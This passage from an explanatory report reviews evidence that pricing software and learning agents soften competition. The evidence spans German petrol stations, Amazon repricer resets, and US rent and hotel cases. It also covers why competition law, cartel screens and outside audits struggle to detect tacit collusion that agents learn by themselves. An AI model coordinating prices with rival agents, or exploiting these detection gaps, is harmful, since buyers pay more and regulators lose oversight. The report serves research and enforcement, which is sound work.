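or about one in four. Discarding weak breaks would lower that figure. The stronger evidence is the timing, since most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests that the software became widely available. Random breaks would not have bunched there. The timing supports the method for the population of stations, but it can't confirm that any particular station bought anything.

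The choice of markers also affects which stations count as adopters. In a December 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues used three markers, including the average size of price changes, and classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters. Misclassified stations would normally make the estimated effect of the software too small, because they make the two groups more alike. They would bias it upwards only if whatever caused the false breaks also raised margins.

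### Allowing for the stations' own choice

Even a perfect list of adopters would not show how the software affected margins. A station might buy it because it has an ambitious manager or because local competition has changed, and either could affect its margin even without the software.

Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrument, meaning something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with the station's margin. Their instrument was adoption by the headquarters of the station's brand. A brand that favours the software may subsidise it or train its stations to use it, as brands have done with electronic payment, and presumably doesn't adopt it because of conditions at one station. They first predicted each station's adoption from its brand's decision, then tested whether margins rose with predicted adoption.

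The researchers couldn't observe the brands' decisions either, so they used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software according to the break test. If a brand changed its pricing policy everywhere at the same time as it rolled out the software, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the policy change. In the 2020 draft, the researchers also used a different instrument, the availability and quality of local broadband, because cloud-based software is of little use without a good connection. The resulting estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

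### Margins rose only where stations had competitors

Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, according to Clark and Ershov's summary of the version that the journal accepted. The average conceals the study's most important result, which is that margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations they rose only if all the stations adopted:

| Market | Effect of adoption on margins |
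|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Increase of almost 40 per cent |

The size of the last effect is less certain than its direction. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, puts the effect at 30 per cent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still quotes a 2020 draft's figure of 28 per cent for two-station markets, and says the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude.

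Margins rose only where all the competing stations had the software, which suggests that it changed how they compete. If the software had raised margins just by forecasting demand or tracking wholesale prices more accurately, stations with no competitors should have gained too, as should stations that adopted it when their neighbour did not. Neither group did, which is good evidence against this innocent explanation.

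The study is less informative about how this happened. Clark and Ershov report that in markets where every station had adopted, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, while its response to price increases did not change. In the 2020 draft, the more expensive of two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. This could be a learned reward-punishment scheme, but a fixed rule to match any cut at once would produce the same pattern, and a rival gains little from a cut it knows will be matched. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also mention the possibility that the algorithms make correlated mistakes.

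### Signs of learning

According to Clark and Ershov, vendors say that their petrol software learns from past data and from the results of its own prices, and that most clients let it run without human intervention. Independent evidence about the code is scarce. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as the supplier of software that German stations widely adopted, but Assad and colleagues could not tell which program any station used, or whether two neighbours had the same one. This matters because a shared program could coordinate its clients' prices without any learning. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show directly which program each station uses.

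The best hint that the software was learning is that, in the 2020 draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations in a market had adopted it. A fixed matching rule should take effect as soon as someone switches it on, whereas an agent that learns needs time. But margins could also have risen late because operators limited the new software until they trusted it, or because the vendor changed the rules in an update.

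The delay is also too short for the kind of learning in the simulations. Frick notes that the German stations changed their prices about once an hour on average. At that pace, Calvano and colleagues' agents would have needed nearly a century to learn, and Frick's faster agents about six years. Training on historical data could have given the commercial agents a head start, but such data cannot show how a rival's newly installed agent will react. The petrol results therefore show that pricing software can soften competition in a real market, but not that it does so in the same way as the simulated agents.

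Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. An individual operator would have had even less reason for suspicion, because it would have seen its margin improve after buying software whose vendor had promised such an improvement. Clark and Ershov observe that the average gain matches what vendors advertise. To tell whether the gain came from better forecasting or from weaker competition, the operator would have needed to know whether a nearby competitor had bought the software too.

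### Unequal pricing speed

Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers could change their prices every hour, while others did so only once a week. The fastest retailers charged the lowest prices for the same products and responded quickly when slower rivals changed theirs.

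The standard market shows why this can make everything dearer. Suppose seller 1 sets its price once a week and seller 2 uses software that always moves straight to its most profitable price given seller 1's. Seller 1 knows that undercutting is pointless, because the software will respond before the cut has won many customers. It does better to charge more and let the software follow it upwards:

| | Slow seller | Fast seller |
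|---|---|---|
| Price if both set prices at the same time | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Profit if both set prices at the same time | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Price if one reacts faster | 1.64 | 1.54 |
| Profit if one reacts faster | 0.237 | 0.295 |

The average collusion index is nearly 0.4, although neither seller has punished or threatened the other. The fast seller picks its best price each time, which a fixed formula can do, so the software doesn't have to learn. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that the harm from such software is in some respects a more serious threat than algorithmic collusion, because a single firm can cause it without the special conditions that collusion needs.

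This effect would make the audit for calibrated regret misleading. Given the fast seller's actual price, the slow seller could have earned about 0.016 more per period by charging 1.50. That regret is almost the same as for a seller in the collusive pair at 1.70. The fast seller has no regret and would pass, even though its software is the reason both prices are high.

Brown and MacKay tracked when retailers changed their posted prices. This timing is good evidence of differences in speed, but it is harder to tell how those differences affect price levels, because a retailer with slow technology may also have more loyal customers or higher costs. They used an economic model to separate these influences and estimated that prices were about 5 per cent higher than if all five retailers had set them simultaneously. That estimate depends on how well the model describes demand.

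Speed alone does not explain the German results very well. If it did, margins should have risen when just one station adopted pricing software, and they did not. Lee counts both the German study and the study that proposed the speed mechanism among the few that deal with sellers whose technology differs.

### Repricing on Amazon

Third-party sellers on Amazon use pricing software called repricers, many of which follow fixed undercutting rules. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff used an event study, which lines up sellers by the date they started using a repricer and compares prices before and after. Sellers cut their prices by about 17 per cent on average when they started using one, and market prices fell by about 10 per cent. An authority looking only at these averages would conclude that repricers benefit buyers.

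But constant undercutting is bad for sellers, and repricing companies have developed "resetting" strategies to escape it. For example, two sellers might undercut each other down to 10.00. At two in the morning, when few people are shopping, one repricer raises its price to 15.00. The other is set to stay a cent below its rival, so it moves to 14.99, and the undercutting begins again from the higher price. Both prices rise even though neither repricer has learned anything and the second has no instruction to cooperate.

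Musolff found that when a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted such a strategy, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. The resulting cycles look like the Edgeworth cycles that Klein's agents produced, but according to Musolff, the data are better explained by a model in which sellers choose a simple rule to set their prices for them. In that model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Cycles were relatively rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller that used a repricing tool.

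Resets are easier to see than most of the behaviour in the simulations, because the cycle appears in posted prices and an operator can find the reset among its own repricer's settings. Cost changes are unlikely to explain a price that jumps at regular intervals and then falls a cent at a time. A seller might reset in the hope of escaping a price war without expecting anyone to follow, but the software's marketing makes its purpose clearer. The Sling, a publication on antitrust economics, quotes repricing companies that offer to "avoid price wars" and "look to raise prices 24/7". It adds that repricers may use fixed rules, machine learning or both, so an outsider who sees a cycle can't assume that someone programmed it.

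A researcher can also study a market by selling in it. For a doctoral thesis, Bramante (2024) designed a repricer and ran it on Amazon to assess how off-the-shelf commercial repricers affect competition. This is the closest field equivalent to the forced price cut, because the researcher controls one side of the interaction and knows exactly what its software is doing. However, the researcher must sell the product and can test only rivals who also sell it.

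### Other marketplaces and advertising

*Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting, 2024) examined Bol, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. A 2021 working-paper version covered about 2,800 popular products over a little more than two months. It found that sellers who appeared to use algorithms could raise or lower the price of the most prominent offer. Prices were particularly high where two such sellers competed with each other and had few other rivals.

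This resembles the German result, since the number of competitors using software mattered more than whether any one of them did. But a two-month comparison of products cannot show what prices were before sellers automated, and sellers may prefer to automate where margins are already high. Price patterns also cannot show whether the algorithms had learned to coordinate or were following rules such as matching the leading offer.

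Coordination can lower prices when sellers also compete on something besides price, such as advertising. Amazon sellers bid for advertisements, and the cost of these bids raises their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models sellers whose Q-learning agents choose both prices and bids. When shoppers' search costs are high, the agents learn to bid less, and part of the saving reaches buyers. The field data are consistent with this, since the relationship between algorithm use and prices was less positive where estimated search costs were higher.

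The evidence for this is indirect. The study measures algorithm use with an index and does not observe the software, and products with high search costs may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, though, a monitor looking for high prices would miss this coordination, because its most visible effect is lower prices.

### Rents in the United States

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2026) had better information about who used pricing software. They collected data on adoption decisions by the companies that manage US apartment buildings and matched them with rents and occupancy, so they did not have to infer adoption from the rents they were trying to explain.

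Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with the software followed the market more closely, raising rents more in good times and lowering them more in bad times than other buildings did. Better forecasting would produce this pattern without any weakening of competition, so they needed another way to test for coordination.

One study compared a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit with one in which landlords using the same software maximise their joint profit, and the comparison favoured the joint-profit model. Once a researcher has estimated demand, each model implies a cost for every apartment, just as a price of 1.70 in the standard market implies a cost of 1.26 if the sellers compete and a lower one if they collude. The researcher can then judge which costs are more believable. If a building's implied cost under the competitive model rises whenever its neighbours adopt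 the same software, that model is probably wrong, because the neighbours' software shouldn't affect what it costs to run the building.

This method distinguishes competition from coordination better than a simple comparison of rents, but it relies on the demand estimate. If the researcher misjudges how readily tenants would move elsewhere, both sets of implied costs are wrong. The main rental programs also came from a vendor that served competing landlords, and lawsuits accuse it of helping them to coordinate. The result is therefore evidence about a shared pricing system, and we can infer little from it about whether separate agents can learn to coordinate by themselves.

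### An average effect is not a detected case

Each of these studies estimates an effect by averaging over many sellers. Averaging removes most of the chance differences between markets, so it can reveal an effect too small to recognise in any single market.

The effect of pricing software on petrol margins is much easier to detect across many markets than in one. In the 2020 draft, adoption by both stations in a two-station market raised the average margin by 3.2 cents a litre. Suppose that margins in such markets also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 cents. Across 100 adopting markets, the standard error of the average is only 0.3 cents, so a 3.2-cent increase is clear. In a single market, the same increase is about one standard deviation, and roughly one in seven unaffected markets would show a rise at least as large.

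An authority that treated such a rise as a sign of coordination would mostly investigate stations in unaffected markets. If 50 of 1,000 markets were affected, about 25 of them would show a rise of 3.2 cents or more, but so would about 136 of the other 950. Only about one in six of the markets it flagged would be affected, and it would miss half of the affected ones.

Real margins do change by such amounts for reasons unrelated to software. DICE, a competition research institute in Düsseldorf, and the economic research centre ZEW compared about 15,000 German stations in the two weeks before and after a new fuel-price regulation took effect in April 2026 (DICE, 2026). Margins on petrol rose by about six cents a litre, nearly twice the increase in the 2020 draft, and rose more at small chains and independents than at large chains. The study also shows how quickly researchers can use the German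 database to measure a nationwide change when they know its date. A change in one local market on an unknown date is much harder to find.

*Collusion and Price Transmission*, a student paper by Hagman (2024), used the same database to look for colluding pairs of brands by testing whether a station's prices depended on which brand was nearby. Hagman then checked the suspected pairs for a commonly used sign of collusion, a reluctance to pass on falls in the price of crude oil, and found no difference between them and other stations. Either the sign is unreliable or the method picked the wrong pairs, and nobody had an independent list of colluding brands to check against.

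The field studies also depend on hindsight. The break test compares a station's behaviour before and after each possible date, so it needs data from a period after the change. An authority applying it in July 2017 would have had only a few weeks of such data for the stations that had just adopted and, if the draft's timing is right, would have found no increase in margins for another year. Assad and colleagues circulated their first draft in July 2020, using prices that were then between one and a half and four and a half years old.

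## What competition authorities look for and how cases came to light

Competition authorities look mainly for contact between firms, or for confidential data passing between them, because competition law forbids agreements between competitors. In most jurisdictions, a firm that decides alone may charge a high price and take account of how its rivals will react. Proof that pricing software had raised petrol prices in a town would therefore not be enough to show that anyone broke the law.

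### The agreement requirement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling on hotel prices in Atlantic City, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explains that all three words require some form of agreement, such as a "meeting of minds". People outside a conspiracy seldom have direct proof of one, so they may rely on circumstantial evidence. Similar behaviour by several firms is not enough, and they must also point to "plus factors" that make an agreement more likely. The court lists a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy, but there can be others.

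Two learning agents that have settled at a price of 1.70 in the standard market would leave little evidence of this kind. Their operators have a motive to collude, but so does every firm with few competitors. Each agent passes up a price cut that would raise its profit immediately, which seems to go against its operator's interest unless one accounts for the rival's retaliation. Nothing implies a traditional conspiracy, because nobody has communicated.

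European law is similar. According to the OECD's note for the G7, an agreement under Article 101 of the EU treaty requires some form of communication and a sense of mutual commitment, and firms are allowed to adapt to what they expect their competitors to do. The UK prohibition is much the same, but the CMA can also use a market investigation to remedy problems caused by coordination, without establishing that the firms had any common understanding.

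When competitors use the same software, the legal question is usually who supplied which data and who knew about it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes an emerging consensus among US courts that a claim may go ahead if competitors gave a vendor confidential information that it pooled to recommend prices, but is otherwise likely to be dismissed. In Europe, the leading case is Eturas, about Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The European Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they publicly distanced themselves from the cap, reported it, or rebutted the presumption in another way, such as by systematically giving larger discounts.

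Both approaches depend on what people did or knew. An operator whose agent has learned from posted prices has shared nothing and may not know that its prices are above the competitive level.

### Harrington's proposal to prohibit pricing rules

In 2018 Joseph Harrington proposed that the law deal with such cases by prohibiting certain pricing algorithms, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. He argued that courts look for communication between competitors because they cannot observe managers' strategies, such as an intention to punish a price cut. A pricing agent's strategy is stored in software, so an authority could in principle examine it directly.

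Someone would have to decide which algorithms to prohibit. Harrington suggested doing this by research:

1. Let agents learn in simulated markets.
2. Separate the runs that end in collusion from those that end in competition.
3. Look for properties that the pricing rules have in the first group and lack in the second.
4. Prohibit pricing rules with those properties.

An authority could then check a firm's agent by reading its code, or by feeding it different market conditions and observing the prices it returns.

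It is hard to find a property that only collusive pricing rules have. Competitive sellers also answer price cuts with cuts, so a ban on doing so would prohibit ordinary competition. In the forced-cut example from the 2020 experiment, one agent cut its price from 1.78 to 1.62 and its rival dropped to 1.54. Under the experiment's demand formula, 1.54 is also the most profitable reply to 1.62 for a seller that cares only about the current period. The collusive agent differs from such a seller by then helping to bring the price back to 1.78, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that such a return can follow almost any disturbance.

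A second objection is that the owner of a sophisticated model may be unable to understand it, which makes it difficult to hold the owner accountable. *Collusion in Algorithmic Pricing* (Löfström, Ralsmark and Johansson, 2021), a report for the Swedish competition authority, raises this objection when discussing a related idea, suing operators for negligently failing to understand what their algorithms were doing. The objection is stronger against a negligence claim than against Harrington's rule, because an auditor can query a frozen policy without understanding how it works.

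The research is also less settled than the proposal requires. Economists still disagree about whether Q-learning agents' prices stay high because of the punishments the agents learn, and agents that use newer methods may have different properties. Simpler prohibitions don't avoid the problem, since Courthoud's agents reached high prices without seeing their rivals' prices. The audit for calibrated regret avoids the question because it tests a seller's prices instead of the rule that sets them.

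Some critics thought there was nothing to prohibit. In 2017 the legal scholar Nicolas Petit called the literature on AI and competition law the closest his field had come to science fiction. Simulations and the German petrol study have since weakened that criticism. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) argues more cautiously that blanket bans could do more harm than good, because pricing software also helps firms manage stock and respond to demand.

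Legislators have so far chosen narrower rules. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, California and other US states have restricted algorithmic pricing tools, mostly in rental housing.

### Cartel screens and learning agents

Authorities also screen markets for signs of collusion. A screen is a statistical test on market data that identifies markets for closer investigation but cannot prove collusion by itself. Most screens are based on what economists know about human cartels.

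The simplest screen flags prices that vary unusually little. Cartel members find it difficult to renegotiate, so they tend to leave the agreed price alone. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the price divided by its average. Learning agents have nothing to renegotiate, and prices never stopped cycling in about a third of Calvano and colleagues' sessions. If two agents alternate between 1.62 and 1.78, their average price is 1.70 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so the coefficient is 4.7 per cent. Two honest sellers with a steady cost of 1.26 who both charge 1.70 in every period have a coefficient of zero, so the screen would rank them as more suspicious than the agents.

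Firms could also defeat this screen on purpose. In a 2019 joint study, the French and German authorities warned that a cartel could program its software to create occasional price differences, for instance when demand was low and the differences would cost it nothing.

Parallel price movement is another traditional sign of collusion, because a cartel is easier to run if everyone charges the same price. But software that follows competitors' prices produces parallel movement whether or not anyone is colluding. Nazzini and Henderson recount that Chen and colleagues looked for pricing software on Amazon by searching for sellers whose prices closely tracked those of others. A screen for parallel prices would therefore tend to find markets where sellers have automated their pricing. It would also miss the 37 per cent of sessions in the 2020 experiment in which the two agents settled on different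 constant prices.

Some screens test for changes over time. A sharp rise in margins that costs do not explain may mark the start of a cartel, and a sudden fall followed by a return to the old level may be a price war that punished a cartel member for cheating. A pricing agent trained before deployment might charge high prices from its first day, leaving no break to find. Agents that learn after deployment may raise prices too gradually to produce a clear break. Once two agents' pricing has settled, neither has much reason to start a price war.

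Patterns that appear can be ambiguous. In the 2021 version of the Bol study, Wieting and Sapi found prices that rose sharply and then fell gradually 11 per cent of the time. They thought collusion, tacit or otherwise, was the most likely explanation. Musolff found similar cycles on Amazon, but there the software was following instructions to reset its price.

Bid screens are the most developed kind of screen but the least applicable to learning pricing agents. In a public tender, every firm offers a price for the same contract and the buyer keeps a record of the losing offers, so an authority can check whether the bids are suspiciously close together or whether the losers seem to have bid high on purpose. A shop's posted price comes with no record of losing offers.

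Even with good data, a bid screen may not work outside the market it was built for. Huber, Imhof and Ishii, whose results Nazzini and Henderson report, trained computer models to recognise collusive tenders in Japan and Switzerland. Models trained and tested on Japanese tenders classified 93 to 97 per cent correctly. When models were trained in one country and tested in the other, the best classified 82 to 88 per cent correctly, and a simpler type only 58 to 62 per cent. Japanese firms had more information about costs, so their competitive bids were about as close together as collusive bids in Switzerland. Measuring each tender against its national average raised the figure for the best models to between 85 and 90 per cent.

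That correction was possible because the researchers had known cartels from both countries. Authorities have no confirmed examples of collusion that agents learned by themselves, so they cannot adjust a screen for it in the same way. Even their examples of human cartels may be unrepresentative. Nazzini and Henderson cite estimates that authorities detect only 10 to 30 per cent of cartels. More than 90 per cent of EU prosecutions between 1998 and 2017 began with a leniency application, in which a cartel member confesses in return for a lower fine or none. The cartels that members report may well be the least stable.

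Several authorities collect online prices once a day, which can also be too slow to catch what pricing agents do. When Wieting and Sapi checked Bol about every two hours, they recorded 28 price changes per product per day. When they checked a different set of products every half hour, they recorded 292. The products differed, but much of the gap is probably changes that the slower collection missed. In the 2020 experiment, retaliation was usually over in five to seven periods. If agents changed their prices every hour, a price war could begin and end between two daily snapshots.

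### An invented base-rate example

As with the petrol margins, most of the markets a screen flags may be competitive if collusion is rare, even when the screen is much more accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that an authority screens 1,000 markets, of which 20 are collusive. The screen flags 80 per cent of the collusive markets and 5 per cent of the competitive ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
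|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive markets | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Competitive markets | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All markets | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged markets, or about one in four, are collusive. For ordinary cartels this is still useful, because the authority has cut its list from 1,000 markets to 65, and a market on the new list is about twelve times as likely to be collusive as one picked at random. The authority can then search for messages, meetings and witnesses to find out which of the 65 markets have cartels.

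If the 20 markets are collusive because agents learned to keep prices high, that second step fails. Investigators would find no messages in any of the 65 markets, and the 16 would look like the other 49. They would need other evidence, such as reliable cost figures or the frozen policies of all the sellers.

The screen may also catch fewer collusive markets. If it caught 40 per cent of them instead of 80, it would flag 8 collusive markets and the same 49 competitive ones, so about one in seven flagged markets would be collusive.

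If a second screen were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, running it on the flagged markets would narrow them to about 13 collusive markets and between two and three competitive ones. But the two screens' mistakes are likely to be related. A rise in costs that competitors share could raise every seller's price at once and trigger both a screen for parallel movement and one for structural breaks.

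### What authorities say they can detect

Authorities have discussed self-learning agents for almost a decade, but have reported mostly on whether the risk is real and less on how they would recognise it. In its first paper on the subject, in 2017, the OECD raised the possibility that algorithms could reach collusive outcomes without anyone programming them to, but concluded that nobody yet knew how likely this was.

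The French and German competition authorities were fairly reassuring in their 2019 study. They argued that agents would need a long time to learn, that firms might have to tolerate losses in the meantime, that real markets keep changing, and that differences between firms and their algorithms would make coordination harder. They concluded that existing law was enough to deal with the concerns they could foresee. For shared software, they distinguished alignment at the level of code, where competitors use the same or similar algorithms, from alignment at the level of data, where an algorithm draws on information from several competitors. Investigators can look for either in contracts, code and data files.

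The Swedish experiments two years later cast doubt on one of these reassurances. Löfström and colleagues simulated agents that differed from each other or had learned at different times, to represent firms that had not coordinated their choice of software. They concluded that such agents can still be expected to reach collusive prices. A firm with a better agent took a larger share of the profit, and the threat of another seller entering the market lowered prices. Grondin and colleagues found that differences between agents were a greater obstacle to high profits, so the question remains open. The Swedish experiments also show only that high prices can arise in a simulation, where the researchers already know the competitive price.

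By 2023 the OECD had moved its attention to shared software. Its background note that year, *Algorithmic Competition*, says that the size of the threat from self-learning algorithms is disputed and that the biggest threat is several competitors using the same vendor's software. It suggests that authorities could identify the markets where this happens, which is much easier than detecting what an agent has learned. The OECD also warns that techniques for auditing algorithms work better on a single firm's conduct than on coordination.

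An Italian case shows how limited an outside audit can be, even for a single firm. The competition authority examined the algorithm that chooses which seller Amazon features most prominently, but had no access to the internal system and could only feed in test cases and observe the results. According to the OECD, this approach may not capture how such an algorithm works overall or what it will do after it has learned more.

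The G7 note of October 2025 still described tacit collusion through the mere interaction of algorithms as a "hypothetical risk". The OECD found few cases of any kind involving pricing algorithms, and nearly all were based on traditional theories such as price-fixing or the exchange of information. Companies and experts consulted by the Japanese authority in 2025 thought it "somewhat unrealistic" that separate algorithms would end up acting in parallel, because firms have different data and analyse it differently. They may be right about most markets, but firms that use pricing software have an interest in giving that answer. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) lists how to attribute intent and what standard of evidence to apply among the unsolved problems of enforcement.

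The most confident statement comes from the UK's CMA, which said in March 2026 that it was "actively screening for algorithmic collusion" and had built up the expertise to investigate algorithmic systems. The CMA doesn't explain what its screen measures, how often the screen is wrong, or whether it has flagged any markets. It describes screening as one part of a wider body of evidence and does not claim it can recognise collusion from prices alone.

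The CMA's other methods rely on people. Firms can now apply for leniency if they exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and informants can earn up to £250,000 for reporting a cartel. The CMA also advises firms that use language models for pricing to test how the models respond to differently worded prompts, and to explicitly instruct them not to collude. These steps would not show an operator how its agent behaves against a competitor's agent in the market.

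*Computational Antitrust*, a survey of 25 agencies, finds that the agencies mainly use new tools to detect bid-rigging, analyse documents and monitor the news. Spain's tool, BRAVA, learns from past bids and maps the relationships between bidders. Chile collects daily prices for more than 80,000 products and looks for anomalies. Colombia tracks supermarket prices and air fares, and Pakistan tests its price data for structural breaks.

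The survey also warns that agencies may pursue whatever their tools can measure. Bid-rigging leaves clear statistical traces, so agencies invest in detecting it and may neglect conduct that is equally harmful but harder to quantify. Tacit collusion between learning agents seems to be an example.

A lack of data can hinder screening even for bid-rigging. The CMA released a screening tool for public buyers in 2017, based on nearly 500 bids, and withdrew it in January 2020. Nazzini and Henderson blame the lack of a central collection of tender data, because no single buyer could gather enough bids to improve the tool. They consider another CMA tool more successful. It searches online prices for signs that a manufacturer is forcing shops to keep their prices up, and the idea for it came from an investigation in which the CMA had seen how firms did this.

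### How actual cases came to light

The UK poster case of 2016 came to light when GB eye, one of the two sellers, reported the cartel to the CMA and escaped a fine under the leniency policy. The US Department of Justice had brought a similar case in 2015 against a poster seller, David Topkins, who had conspired with competitors and written computer code to carry out the agreement. It is less clear what first alerted the US investigators.

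Eturas also came to light through an insider, when one of the travel agencies told the Lithuanian authority what was happening. The message about discounts was the central evidence.

RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords, came to public attention through an investigation that the news organisation ProPublica published in October 2022. ProPublica reported the next month that the Department of Justice had opened an inquiry. The department sued in August 2024 together with several states. It accused RealPage and landlords of sharing confidential information and aligning their prices, and accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

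The resulting settlements deal mostly with data. RealPage's settlement, as Conventus Law describes it, bars the company from using competitors' data when its software recommends rents, and from training its models on current or recent competitor data. The company must also change features that encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically. A separate agreement bars the landlord Cortland from using outside pricing software unless a court-appointed monitor supervises it. The litigation continues, and Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports a proposed settlement with another large landlord and a ruling that allows several states to pursue their claims against RealPage and three others.

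None of these restrictions would apply to a landlord whose own agent learned from publicly advertised rents. Calder-Wang and Kim's study of US rents supports the suspicion of coordination among users of software like RealPage's, but it did not prompt the case.

The Atlantic City case began in 2023, when hotel guests sued. They allege that casino-hotels sent current, confidential room rates and occupancy figures to Rainmaker, a pricing program owned by the software company Cendyn. Rainmaker allegedly combined the data to recommend rates to each hotel. According to the complaint, Cendyn said that its clients charged the recommended rate 90 per cent of the time.

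The guests did use market data. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes their allegation that rates rose in parallel while occupancy fell. A screen might pick up this pattern, since competing hotels would normally cut their rates to fill empty rooms. But hotels with rising costs might also charge more and accept fewer guests, so the claim needed the alleged exchange of data to connect the hotels.

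The trial court dismissed the complaint because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves, partly because they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. In July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed, holding that the allegations were enough to support a finding of conspiracy. It ruled only on whether the case could proceed, so nobody has yet had to prove that the hotels pooled their data or that guests overpaid. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible conflict with an August 2025 ruling in which another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar complaint about Las Vegas hotels and the same vendor.

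In the UK, the CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott on 24 February 2026 and announced it in March. It suspects them of sharing sensitive information through STR, a data service owned by CoStar. The official case page, *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), records neither a finding against them nor what prompted the investigation. CoStar told the trade magazine HOTELS that it was surprised by the CMA's interest in a long-standing service that governments also use. HOTELS also reported that CoStar and hotel chains had faced similar claims before, so the CMA may have drawn on earlier allegations. In its announcement, the CMA describes a suspected exchange of information between competitors and does not suggest that any software learned to collude.

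In one older case, a public body first spotted a problem in market data. In 2013 the monitor of Alberta's wholesale electricity market raised concerns that companies were using recognisable price patterns to show competitors who had made their anonymous offers. Nazzini and Henderson report that a machine-learning model could identify the company behind an offer with 86 per cent accuracy. Companies appeared to randomise their prices after the monitor's report, and the model's accuracy fell, but it returned to 82 per cent within three months. The monitor had every offer in the market and was looking for a signal between firms, which two learning agents need not send if they react only to each other's ordinary prices.

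| Case | What first brought it to light | Link between the sellers |
|---|---|---|
| UK poster sellers | Leniency application by one seller | Agreement not to undercut each other |
| Lithuanian travel agencies | Report from one agency | Message about a cap on discounts |
| Alberta electricity | The market monitor's analysis of offers | Price patterns that revealed who was bidding |
| RealPage | Journalism | Shared software that used competitors' confidential data |
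| Atlantic City hotels | Lawsuit by guests | Shared software that allegedly pooled confidential data |
| UK hotels | Not disclosed | Suspected exchange of data through an analytics service |

### No known case rests on learning alone

As of late 2026, no known case rests only on agents that learned to keep prices high. Nazzini and Henderson wrote in 2024 that purely automated conduct had not been tested in enforcement, and the OECD found no precedent in 2025. The hotel and rental cases since then all involve a shared vendor and confidential data. The Canadian authority is investigating possible uses of algorithms to set rents, and a data company that gives petrol stations guidance on pricing. Its concerns, as far as it has described them, also involve a shared vendor and confidential data. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the European Commission has several ongoing investigations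 into algorithmic pricing but has not yet found an infringement. The Commission has published too little about them to show whether they involve the same concerns.

The absence of cases about learned collusion is weak evidence that it is rare. A leniency applicant has to know it has something to confess. Journalists and customers found RealPage and Rainmaker because many competitors were openly buying the same product. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice pointed out in a speech, summarised by Morrison Foerster, that engineers, data scientists, salespeople and vendors may each know part of an algorithmic pricing arrangement, so more people could report it. But if two firms each train their own agent on public prices, their engineers have no arrangement to report.

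Authorities also have little reason to pursue such a market under the ordinary prohibition, because without an agreement they would probably lose. The CMA can instead investigate a whole market without having to prove an agreement. It would still have to show that competition was working badly, using cost and demand estimates that the firms could dispute.

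## People who supervise or compete with pricing software

The manager who runs a pricing agent sees more of its behavior than any investigator does, and could in principle notice weaker competition first. But managers judge the software by what it earns. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied a company that recommends room prices to hotels and wins customers by showing how hotels' revenues changed after they started using its software.

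A budget hotel chain in China used a similar measure, revenue per available room, for a learning agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this rose by 11.8 per cent on average across five hotels. Some hotels filled more rooms and others charged more. Nothing suggests that competition weakened in either case, but revenue could have risen just as much if it had.

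### Two explanations for the same profit

Suppose two sellers in the standard market, each with a unit cost of 1, install pricing agents and their prices rise from 1.47 to 1.70. The agents may have learned not to undercut each other. Or buyers may have come to value the products more and care less about price, and the agents may have adjusted to that. In that case, 1.70 would be the competitive price, as in the earlier example of loyal customers.

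| What the manager sees | Before | After, with weaker competition | After, with a better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Share of buyers | 0.471 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Profit per period | 0.223 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

Profit rises by 36 per cent whether competition has weakened or demand has changed, and knowing the cost doesn't help the manager tell which has happened. The manager could learn more by cutting the price to 1.57 for one period, before the rival reacts. If competition has weakened, the cut raises the seller's share to 0.56 and its profit to 0.32. If demand has changed, the share rises only to 0.51 and profit falls to 0.29.

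The manager would need to repeat even this test, because with 100 potential buyers a day they would have to distinguish 56 sales from 51, and chance alone typically moves either figure by about five. They would also have to wait for any price war to end before trying again.

### What to look for in a pricing log

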